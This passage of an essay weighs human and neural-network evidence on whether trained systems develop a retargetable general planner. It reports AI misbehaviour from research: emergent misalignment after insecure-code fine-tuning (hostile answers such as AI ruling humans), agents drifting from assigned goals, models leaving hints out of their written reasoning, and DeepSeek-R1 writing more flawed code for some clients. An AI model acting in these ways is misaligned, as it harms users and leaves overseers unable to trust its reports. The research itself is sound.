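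A stronger study would test patients' planning on both gambling and a neutral subject, before their first dose and again some months later, and compare them with patients who started a different treatment. If the patients with new compulsions planned as well as before on the neutral subject and applied the same skill to gambling, that would be the best human evidence yet for a planner that can be given a new goal from outside.

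### Time to retrain, and skills with many uses

Newton's forty years are an extreme case, but converts and people who become addicted usually have months or years to learn what their new aims require. In that time, a mind without a separable planner could also come to pursue those aims well, by slowly building new habits and dropping old ones. The Parkinson's patients had weeks or months, which is still enough time to learn a good deal from slot machines. A mind with a replaceable goal would plan well for the new one on the first day, but none of these researchers observed people that early.

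People also choose their new goals with their abilities in mind. Gathmann and Schönberg found that workers moved to similar tasks, and converts probably do the same. A teacher who converts, for example, is more likely to run a Bible class than to repair the church roof. Skills may therefore seem to survive a change of goals partly because people choose new goals that suit the skills they already have.

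The skills that most obviously survive are those that already served many goals. Newton learned to read, write and keep accounts long before he commanded a ship, and he had used all three for many purposes before he used them against the slave trade. A mother who becomes addicted bargains with dealers using skills she once practised on landlords and shopkeepers. It would be surprising if such widely used skills stopped working when one goal was replaced. A skill that had served only one final goal would be a better test, but adults have few such skills, and a person who gave up the goal would have little reason to show whether the skill remained.

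## How far people can observe their own reasoning

Most people feel that they are the same thinker when they finish one job and start another, but this impression is evidence about the mind's structure only if people can observe how they think, and experiments suggest that they often can't. John Newton, who commanded slave ships and later wrote against the slave trade, presumably felt that he was the same thinker in both roles. The impression gives the structural claim some of its appeal, because one thinker pursuing different goals sounds much like one component that takes the goal as an input.

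### Reasons given afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. People know a lot about the contents of their minds, such as what they are attending to and what they plan to do. But Nisbett and Wilson think that when people are asked why they did something, they look for a plausible cause, much as they would to explain somebody else's behaviour.

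In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left, yet nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

They also describe an older experiment, by Norman Maier in 1931, that is closer to planning. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Most people couldn't find the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. After a few minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving as he wandered around the room, and participants typically had the answer within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some had also seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and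 all of these people said it had helped them and denied that the moving cord had. So when someone solves an odd problem at work and says the answer just came to her, her report is poor evidence about what produced the answer.

A commentary published with Newell and Shanks (2014), *Unconscious influences on decision making*, points out that the shoppers may have gone from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it seemed as good as the last. If so, they were right that position itself didn't sway them, though they didn't report this rule either. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review was selective and that participants' guesses about what the experimenters wanted could explain the data. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that the shoppers may have wanted to avoid looking silly.

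Their most ambitious study, which Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, compared people's reports with the guesses of outsiders. Women read a long application for a counselling job, judged the applicant, and reported how each of five details had affected their judgements. The researchers varied these details, which included whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Observers who never saw the application estimated how such details would affect their own judgements.

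| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants and observers gave very similar answers, whether or not those answers were correct, so Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both relied on the same common beliefs about what influences people. But the comparison is a harder test of self-knowledge than it looks. Each correlation rests on only five averages, which could hide individuals who judged the influences on themselves accurately. Each woman also read only one version of the application. To report the effect of the spilled coffee, she had to know how she would have judged an applicant who hadn't spilled any, which she couldn't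 observe because she never made that judgement.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to catch people giving false reasons for their choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps immediately and at most 26% by the end. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness.

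Independent raters judged people's explanations for the swapped faces to be as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations for real choices. Some participants mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so the swap hadn't completely replaced their memory of it. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed such a swap.

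Hall and colleagues (2010) got similar results with taste and smell. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the two flavours were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found the opposite mistake, in which participants confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they reached it by the wrong action. This suggests that people use their own movements as a clue to what they chose.

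Choice blindness shows that people can invent reasons without noticing, but it doesn't show that they had no access to their real reasons when they chose. They may have known those reasons and quickly forgotten them, since little depended on which face they picked. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps if the task had been to look for them.

Some patients with severe epilepsy gave even more striking explanations after surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, to control their seizures. Each half sees the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left half can speak. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. When he chose related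 pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. The half of his brain that could speak hadn't seen the snow, and he explained without hesitation that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

Gazzaniga and LeDoux reported such explanations in trial after trial. But researchers have studied very few of these patients closely, and years of epilepsy may have reorganised their brains before surgery, so these cases do not establish how often other people give such explanations.

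### People as interpreters of themselves

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has a theory that would explain these mistakes. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), he argues that people know their own thoughts in much the same way as they work out what others are thinking from what they do and say. They have more evidence about themselves, because only they can hear their inner speech and see their mental images, but they still have to interpret it.

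Suppose a woman hears herself think "I'll sell the car". The words might express a decision, a passing wish or a memory of something her husband said. On Carruthers's theory, she works out which it is from the context, so quickly that she feels she simply knows. The theory implies that P.S. was interpreting himself in the same way, but with worse evidence than people usually have.

The theory predicts mistakes of this kind, but they don't prove it, since people might sometimes interpret themselves and at other times have direct access to their thoughts. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, who think the mind has a separate mechanism for detecting its own states, argued in 2003 that some people with autism struggle to work out what others think but can report their own thoughts well. If they are right, the two abilities can't depend on a single capacity. Carruthers disputes their reading of the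 evidence.

### When people report accurately

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) gave people a better chance to describe their decisions accurately. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, which differed on nine attributes such as size and kitchen quality. Another group chose between real movies and had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. Everyone then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and what method they had used to decide. The researchers estimated the actual weights and methods by fitting models to each person's choices.

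Two people with the same weights can choose differently if they use different methods. Suppose two renters both give size a weight of 0.5, and the kitchen and the quiet of the street 0.3 each. One home is larger, and the other has a better kitchen and a quieter street, all by the same margin. A renter who adds everything up chooses the second home, by 0.6 to 0.5. A renter who considers only what matters most to her chooses the first.

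The weights people reported correlated on average 0.80 and 0.86 with the weights fitted to their choices in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of movies. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average guess was 0.44. People knew much less about their method of choosing. About 36% of those choosing homes and 47% of those choosing movies described it correctly, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

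The participants also did better than observers who saw all their choices and earned money for accuracy. The observers' average correlation for weights was 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for movies. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed this comparison as the test of real awareness, and the participants passed it.

There are some reasons for caution about this result. The researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which people seldom do when they rent a home. About half of those choosing homes chose by a single attribute, which is easy to report, though the others' reports were nearly as accurate. Individuals' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Carruthers could also accept the result, because participants could remember what they had said to themselves while choosing, and observers had no access to that inner speech.

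A weight describes what a person wants from a home, so it is close to being part of her goal. The structural claim is about her method, the process she uses to pursue that goal. People in these studies were good at reporting what they wanted but mediocre at reporting how they pursued it.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues argue in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013) that people can learn to observe their methods too. They repeated the choice-blindness experiment with 30 students, but after one of the swapped choices, the experimenter held back the photograph and interviewed the student. She asked the student to picture the moment of choosing and describe step by step how it had gone, but never asked why. Students detected 80% of the swaps after these interviews and 33% without them.

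The interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes and explored choices that had taken about three seconds. Students who spent that many minutes recalling a face would probably notice a swap, whether or not their account of the decision was accurate. The interviewer also knew which photographs had been swapped. The study is good evidence that people can retrieve more about a choice than they usually do, but it doesn't test whether their descriptions of the process were true. Petitmengin and colleagues agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are normally unaware of how they decide.

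### Thinking aloud

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people's reports of their thinking are more trustworthy if they simply voice their thoughts as they work. Saying what is already in their attention may slow them down a little but shouldn't change the order of their thoughts. Asking them to explain themselves does change it, because they then have to think about something else. In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance, while explaining one's steps improved it. Puzzles that need a sudden insight may be an exception, since Jonathan Schooler and colleagues reported in 1993 that people solved fewer of them when they spoke while working.

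Much of the idea that thinking is a search comes from records of people thinking aloud. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw designed the General Problem Solver, a program that compares the current situation with a goal, picks an operation that would reduce the difference, and sets a subgoal if it can't yet carry out that operation. Newell and Simon compared the program's steps with those of people thinking aloud, and their *Human Problem Solving* (1972) analyses many such records in detail.

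In one of their puzzles, each letter stands for a different digit, and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. The solver knows that D is 5. The right-hand column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and there is a 1 to carry. The next column is L + L + 1, which is odd, so R is odd. In the left-hand column, R is 5 plus G and any carry, so R must be 7 or 9. A person who thinks aloud reveals which column she tried first, what she concluded from it, and where she guessed and had to go back. Researchers can check this against the arithmetic and her later moves.

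The record can't show why she turned to that column or how she came to think that R must be odd. She might have worked it out or recognised a familiar pattern, and she would say the same thing either way. Nisbett and Wilson describe an acquaintance who claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. That was only an intermediate result, and it didn't explain how he had remembered his uncle's surname. Likewise, what De Groot's chess players said when they thought aloud didn't show where the best players' moves came from.

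Newell and Simon chose puzzles with clear rules, which people solve in steps that they can put into words. A think-aloud record of someone recognising a friend in a crowd would be almost empty. The method is good at detecting search where it occurs, but it can't show how much of thinking works that way.

### What the impression of one thinker is worth

A person describing her own mind may be like a clerk who answers customers' letters for a courier firm and has never watched a driver at work. The clerk would probably write about how "we" plan our routes, whether the drivers shared one method or each knew a single district by heart. Similarly, a person has one voice, one body and one stream of inner speech, so she would probably feel like one thinker even if many specialised processes supplied her ideas.

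Suppose that people would have the impression of using a single planner with a probability of 95% if they had one shared planner and 90% if they had many specialised ones. Someone who initially considered the two possibilities equally likely should then raise the probability of a shared planner from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. The impression is very weak evidence for a shared planner because both kinds of mind would be almost equally likely to produce it.

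People can also go on believing they have abilities they have lost. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* (Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 30% and 50% of people with moderate to severe brain injuries don't fully recognise their own impairments. One explanation it reviews is that people keep a stored picture of their abilities, and an injury can stop them from updating it. A smaller failure of this kind may be common in healthy people, as with the debaters whose beliefs moved towards the side they had drawn.

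People's knowledge of their current goal deserves more trust than their general impression of how they reason, although Duncan's participants could know a rule and still not act on it. Think-aloud records also deserve more trust, because researchers can compare them with what the person does. They are good evidence that people sometimes search step by step towards a goal that somebody else has set. But Shah's doubts were mostly about where the candidate plans come from, which is the part of thinking people are least able to report.

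## The same tests given to people and to neural networks

Researchers can choose everything a neural network is trained on and switch off one part of the network to see which abilities fail, which they can't do with a person. Many have given trained networks the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. A network may make the same mistakes as a person for different reasons, so the most useful studies also look at how the network reaches its answers.

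### Combining rules learned separately

Cole's participants could combine familiar rules in new ways because the instructions named each rule. In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022) tested whether people and networks could find the component rules for themselves. Participants dragged a pirate to a place in a circular arena, and a coloured shape signalled where to go. In the grid version, one feature (say, the colour) set how far left or right the place was, and the other set how far up or down. In the polar version, one feature set the distance from the centre and the other set the angle. Five colours and five shapes made 25 cues. In each of 14 rounds, participants practised nine cues with feedback and then guessed the places for the other 16.

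Of the people who learned the practised cues, 72% did better than chance on the unpractised cues in the later rounds, compared with 11% of standard networks. The table shows how this depended on which cues they practised.

| Version | Practised cues | People | Standard networks | Networks with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | One row and one column | About 74% | 0% | 83% |
| Grid | Two diagonals | 34% | 39% | 52% |
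| Polar | One ring and one spoke | 84% | 0% | 90% |
| Polar | Diagonal equivalent | 70% | 0% | 14% |

In a row or column, only one feature changes at a time, which helped people work out what each feature did. The standard networks did no better with rows and columns, and in the grid version they did worse. In a second experiment, all the people and networks practised a row and a column. People did better if they finished one before starting the other, but the order made no difference to standard networks.

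Dekker and colleagues narrowed the gap by adding gates to the networks. The gate between a feature and a movement opens only if the two tend to change together from one trial to the next. If the colour changes but the shape doesn't, and the target moves sideways, the network starts to connect colour with sideways movement. The gated networks reproduced most of the human pattern, as the researchers had designed them to do, but they failed on the polar diagonals, where most people succeeded. Dekker and colleagues also point out that people might learn from features that stay the same together, which would have worked equally well in this task. So the gates are a possible explanation of human learning, but the experiment can't confirm it.

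These networks were small, and later work suggests that experience matters more than their failure implied. In 2022, Takuya Ito, Michael Cole and colleagues gave a version of Cole's 64-task design to people and networks. Networks that had first practised the simple parts handled new combinations better, and with less training. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on many tiny invented languages whose word meanings kept changing, so memorising them was useless. The network could then interpret new phrases from a few examples about as accurately as people, and made some of the same mistakes.

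Networks can also reuse parts without anyone designing them to. In 2024, Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo trained networks on 15 simple tasks of the kind used with laboratory animals. They found that several tasks shared patterns of activity, such as one that holds a value in memory. Switching off the units behind one pattern impaired the tasks that relied on it. Similarly, neurons in Tafazoli's monkeys used the same colour signal in two tasks. Because both studies measured activity inside the system, this is better evidence of a similar mechanism than matching test scores would be. A planner could use a shared memory or colour signal, but neither study found a planner.

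### Logic and plausibility

Suppose someone argues that all roses are flowers and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. People often accept this, even though the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. They are less likely to accept an argument of the same form if it concludes that some roses are daisies. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reports this bias toward believable conclusions in people and in several language models, which are networks trained to predict text. The models also did better on Wason's selection task when the rule was realistic.

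However, people and models made different mistakes on Wason's task. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentioned. The models did this less often, but they more often chose the card that makes the "if" part false, like the K in Wason's version. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned their bias from habits of reasoning in human writing, or may have learned that plausible statements are more likely, which helps in predicting text. Neither explanation requires an evolved ability to detect cheats, so the result weakens the case for inferring such an ability from the same pattern in people. However, a model could have picked up the products of that ability from human writing.

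Those models mostly answered at once, but later ones often write out long working first, and the bias shrinks when they do. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) measured the bias on a scale from 0 (plausibility has no effect on judgements of logic) to 1 (plausibility determines them). Step-by-step working reduced it from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to reason at length.

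To find the cause of the content effect, Bertolazzi and colleagues also identified one direction in each model's internal activity that separated arguments it judged valid from those it judged invalid, and another that separated statements it judged true from those it judged false. The two directions were similar (0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), and adding the "true" direction could make a model accept an invalid argument. Part of the content effect in these models therefore comes from overlap between how they represent validity and truth. Nobody has made a comparable intervention in people, so the same behaviour in people could have a different cause. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes work by Kim and colleagues, who found mechanisms for logic in language models that don't depend on content, though world knowledge contaminates them.

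The evidence on newer models is mixed. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that step-by-step working often justified the plausible answer, though the researchers limited each response to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. The gap in accuracy between arguments where logic and plausibility agreed and arguments where they conflicted was 1.4 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B, but 28 for a "thinking" version of Qwen3-Next.

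The figure of 28 is probably misleading. Most of the arguments had implausible or nonsense conclusions, and the study counted both kinds as unbelievable. Going by its totals, a model that rejected every argument without reading it would be right on 78% of the cases where logic and plausibility agreed and on 26% of the others, a gap of 52 points with no influence from beliefs. The Qwen model rejected more than half of the valid arguments, so much of its apparent bias may be a general tendency to reject arguments.

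Wason's task gives clearer evidence that the effect persists in models that reason at length. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) compared rules about what people must or must not do with arbitrary rules about cards. Four reasoning models were 25 to 45 percentage points more accurate on the rules about conduct. Qwen3-32B, for example, solved 98.8% of the conduct problems and 60% of the arbitrary ones.

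People show a gap in the same direction, but Qwen3-32B's errors again point to a different process. On the arbitrary rules, it chose the equivalent of Wason's 7, the card most people miss, in 90% of cases. It always chose the equivalent of the A, so at least three-quarters of its errors came from turning over a card it didn't need, a mistake a cautious checker would make.

### Remembering an order and working one out

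*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in testing whether similar results in people and networks come from similar mechanisms. It studies how both compare things ranked by a quality such as weight or age. Most people know that an elephant is heavier than a hedgehog without ever having compared them. But if they hear that Priya is older than Tom, Tom is older than Ines and Ines is older than Karl, they have to link the statements to compare Priya with Karl.

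Russin and colleagues predicted that the distance between items in an order would have opposite effects on remembering a learned order and on working one out from written statements. Remembered items that are further apart are easier to tell apart, but a longer chain of statements leaves more room for error. Forty people learned an order of seven items from feedback and were more accurate on pairs that were further apart. With new items and written statements about their order, they were slower and less accurate on distant pairs. Small networks trained for the task showed the same reversal, as did 15 of 18 large language models with no special training for it.

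The two processes can also conflict. In another experiment, people read statements about the weights of nine animals and judged which of two was heavier according to them. They did worse when the statements contradicted the animals' real weights. Language models also did worse when the researchers reversed a familiar order, but they became more accurate when they could reason for longer in 98 of 110 combinations of model and subject.

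The researchers then erased the direction inside the networks that represented an item's place in a familiar order. This damaged judgements from memory but left step-by-step reasoning intact. Switching off a few attention heads, the parts of a network that pick out relevant earlier text, damaged the reasoning but not the judgements from memory. Both results held in the small networks and in Qwen3-32B.

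Some findings in people partly parallel those in networks. In a 1999 study, patients with prefrontal damage failed to work out an order from scrambled statements. In a 2006 study, people who took midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs conscious memory, before learning an order did better on new pairs. Russin and colleagues produced a similar gain by switching off attention heads while a network was learning. But the drug study had 11 people in each group, and the patients did a different version of the test. There is good evidence that people and networks both have a fast process that relies on stored knowledge and a slower one that works through statements, but much weaker evidence that the slower process works the same way in both.

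The slower process resembles general-purpose search because it accepts any set of items. How well small networks learned it depended on their training. Networks trained mostly on one order remembered that order well and did badly on new ones. Networks trained on many conflicting orders did the reverse, and networks whose training fell between these extremes did well on both.

### Keeping to a goal

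Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents (language models that take actions over many steps) in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent had standing instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, while news and emails pushed it towards the other aim. All four models, which date from 2024, drifted from their goal to some degree. They had most trouble when they had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to the original one.

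To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's history with meaningless text of the same length, and the agent drifted little. It drifted more when they replaced only its own replies with nonsense, so that the history contained many examples of it behaving badly. Agents may therefore imitate their past behaviour, though the researchers call the evidence only suggestive because most correlations were not statistically significant.

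Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and measured drift at each step as

*D* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*)/*T*,

where *A* is the money invested in line with the goal, *M* is the money invested against it and *T* is the total. A score of 0 means full adherence. All the newer models scored about 0 for 30 steps. But several began to drift when they took over a simulation in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had already drifted. Some also seemed to know the right goal without pursuing it effectively. After a change of goal, they put each quarter's new money into the right shares but kept the old ones. An agent with $80 million in old shares and $20 million in new ones would score 0.8, even if every purchase since the change had followed its instructions.

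The agents' failures look like the goal neglect that Duncan studied. But people's neglect depends largely on how complicated the instructions are, whereas the agents failed because of what they, or another model, had done since receiving them. That is closer to the interference people experience after switching tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending machine business. Every model sometimes went badly off course, with no clear link to whether it had reached the limit on how much text it can take in at once. Goal neglect isn't just forgetting either, but this similarity doesn't show that it has the same cause as the agents' failures.

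An agent may also have a reason to follow its history. A new employee who finds that the fund has always bought green shares might doubt a written instruction to ignore emissions.

Menon and colleagues also ran something close to a retargeting test. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they edited its standing instructions to say that its goal was to minimise emissions, and left its history unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually carried on as before, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting mostly switched. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether the models that carried on failed to detect the change or gave more weight to their history.

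For the models that switched, this result supports the behavioural claim, at least for two goals in one simple environment. The researchers changed the text the models read, as an experimenter does with a person, rather than a goal inside the network. The result therefore doesn't show that the models have one component that receives the goal.

### The purpose of a task

If skills and goals are separate, it should be possible to teach a network a skill without changing its other aims. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

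In the control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security course, and training on nearly identical code largely failed to produce the wider change. The model could learn to write insecure code without becoming hostile, so the skill and the disposition are separable to that extent. Without that stated reason, the purpose implied by the examples spread from one task to many others.

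*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's activity that existed before the model was trained on bad examples, and that four unrelated kinds of bad example all affected. Blocking those directions during training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. The training seems to have strengthened a character the model could already represent, which would explain why narrow training causes broad misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model's activity before the narrow training could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

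A few directions that change a model's behavior on many subjects look more like Carlsmith's goal slot than like a collection of separate habits. But they seem to set a general character, which isn't a goal that a planner could use to work out a route or a budget. The finding also can't show that the goal changed while the model's abilities stayed intact. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially with the judge and the threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't distinguish it from a general loss of capability.

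The closest human comparison is with the debaters. Their assigned side changed their beliefs about the facts but hardly affected how they divided money between charities. However, they had only minutes to prepare, whereas further training alters the network itself, so the contrast is weak evidence about whether people are better protected against this kind of spread.

Other researchers have kept the task the same and changed whom it was for. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, wrote code with security flaws in 19% of cases when the request didn't say whom the code was for, and in about 27% when the request said it was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The location shouldn't affect the quality of the code, so this looks like competence entanglement. It could also be allocation entanglement if the model checked its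 work less carefully for some clients. CrowdStrike suggested that the cause might be emergent misalignment that resulted unintentionally from training the model to follow the Chinese government's positions.

An employee who dislikes a client may also do careless work, but the model may only have learned to associate certain words with worse answers.

### A model's account of its own working

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

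When the model explains how it adds, it does something like what Nisbett and Wilson thought people do when they explain their choices. It learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and it separately learned to add by being trained to predict the right answer. But someone who adds on paper does carry the 1, so the same explanation from her would usually be accurate.

Models can omit what influenced their answers even when they write out their reasoning, although people report their reasoning better when they think aloud. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Most people in Maier's two-cord experiment also failed to mention the hint that had helped them,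 but they may have barely noticed it. The hint was in the text given to the models, and they may have left it out because their training favoured reasoning that looks like a solution.

Models seem to report their goals more accurately. Arike and colleagues asked the agents at the end of each simulation what goal they were following. The models that had drifted furthest were the most likely to state the wrong goal. This matches what Morris and colleagues found in people. But an agent can read the record of its own purchases, and an observer with the same record could often have named the goal too.

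## What the human case can and cannot show about trained AI systems

The claim that trained networks develop retargetable general-purpose search is an inference from one case, the human mind, to systems made in a different way. The inference holds only if people have a general planner that accepts new goals, and if whatever gave them that planner also operates when networks are trained. Experiments on networks leave the claim open, because a network can pass the same tests as a person and still work differently inside.

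### What one species can show

People are proof that a physical system can handle a very wide range of tasks. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope points out that brains need far less training data than GPT-4 did. Designs that learn from much less data must therefore also be possible.

An existence proof doesn't show how common something is. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of capable learning systems develop a general planner, and she starts by treating every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If she picks one system at random and finds a planner, the probability that the share is below *x* becomes *x*². The middle 95% of her estimate then runs from about 16% to 99%, which rules out little. Humans are weaker evidence than that, because nobody picked them at random. Only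 a species with something like general planning would ask the question, so whoever asks it will know of at least one example, however rare such planners are.

It is also hard to say what would count as finding the same thing in a network. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse heading for cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may take the same path through the maze in all three cases. Likewise, a person and a network could both act as if they had one replaceable goal even if their internal workings had little in common.

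### An update with invented numbers

How much people reveal about networks depends on why people can plan so generally. Let *S* be the claim that there is a shared cause, something that gives a general planner to most systems that learn a wide range of tasks, whether they are brains or networks. Let *H* be the claim that people have such a planner. Bayes' rule gives

Pr(*S* | *H*) = Pr(*H* | *S*) Pr(*S*) / [Pr(*H* | *S*) Pr(*S*) + Pr(*H* | not *S*) Pr(not *S*)].

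The numbers here are invented, only to show how the formula behaves. Suppose *S* starts at 30%, and people would have a 90% chance of having a general planner if *S* were true. Suppose also that a trained network has an 80% chance of developing one if *S* is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The network's overall chance of developing a planner is then 38%, before taking the evidence from people into account. The table varies the chance that people would have a planner even if *S* were false, for reasons specific to humans.

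| Chance of a human planner without a shared cause | Probability of a shared cause, given a human planner | Chance that a trained network has a planner |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 73% |
| 30% | 56% | 54% |
| 90% | 30% | 38% |

In the bottom row the human case changes nothing, because people would have had the planner either way.

The table also treats the human planner as certain, which the evidence on people doesn't justify. The numbers in the middle row imply a 48% chance of *H* before any evidence. If the experiments on people raise that to 60%, the probability of a shared cause rises only from 30% to about 36%.

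*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) applies the same form of argument to a different forecast, the "sharp left turn", in which AI systems suddenly become much more general and the methods for keeping them aligned stop working at the same time. Supporters of this forecast cite humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a very short span of evolutionary time. Pope compares them to people who worry that all cars may explode because one company's did, when that company had used landmines as hubcaps and its explosions are no evidence about other companies' cars. Pope thinks the human jump was almost certain to happen for reasons peculiar to evolution, which puts it in the bottom row of the table.

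Mowshowitz asks what we would think if civilisation had instead developed steadily over millions of years and people had consciously tried to spread their genes. He argues that we would surely change our expectations about AI, so what did happen must also count as evidence. He is right about the logic, because if one outcome would change a probability, the opposite outcome must change it the other way. But an outcome that was nearly certain anyway changes it very little. Mowshowitz accepts that if the human jump was sufficiently overdetermined, there is no reason to cite it, and that one should discuss the mechanisms behind it instead. The same applies to planning, where the useful question is which causes brains and networks share.

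### Reasons to expect a shared cause

Wentworth argues that training favours compact solutions because more settings of a network produce them. Suppose a network has 100 adjustable weights and each can take ten values. A solution that requires particular values for only 20 weights leaves the other 80 free, so 10<sup>80</sup> settings implement it. A solution that fixes 30 weights has 10<sup>70</sup>. A process that moves at random among the settings is ten billion times more likely to land on the first solution. This favours general components when they replace many specialised ones. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a chess program that looks ahead, which can be much shorter than a book of memorised openings and might arrive at the same moves.

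Search also involves solving subproblems by further search, so even a system with one permanent final goal has to plan for many temporary ones. One planner that accepts any of these goals takes less room than separate machinery for each. If this is right, a network could develop a planner with a replaceable goal even if its final goal never changed in training.

Thane Ruthenis argues that unfamiliar situations reward generality, and this applies to networks because their training examples seldom repeat. He thinks the pressure toward generality is much stronger when a creature has to cope with whole environments it has never met, and he suspects that human intelligence arose this way. The pressure on networks may be milder because a network that gets an unfamiliar example wrong only has its weights adjusted slightly, while an animal that fails in a new place may die.

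### The cost of searching

The alignment researcher Ivan Vendrov (2022) argues in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that compactness is the wrong criterion for predicting what training produces. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce errors, while the amount of computation the network does for each answer stays fixed. A short program can be very slow. One of the shortest ways to sort a pack of cards is to shuffle it until it happens to be in order, which for ten cards takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, but a network that uses part of its fixed computation to weigh options has less left for a better first guess. Vendrov therefore thinks training may well produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

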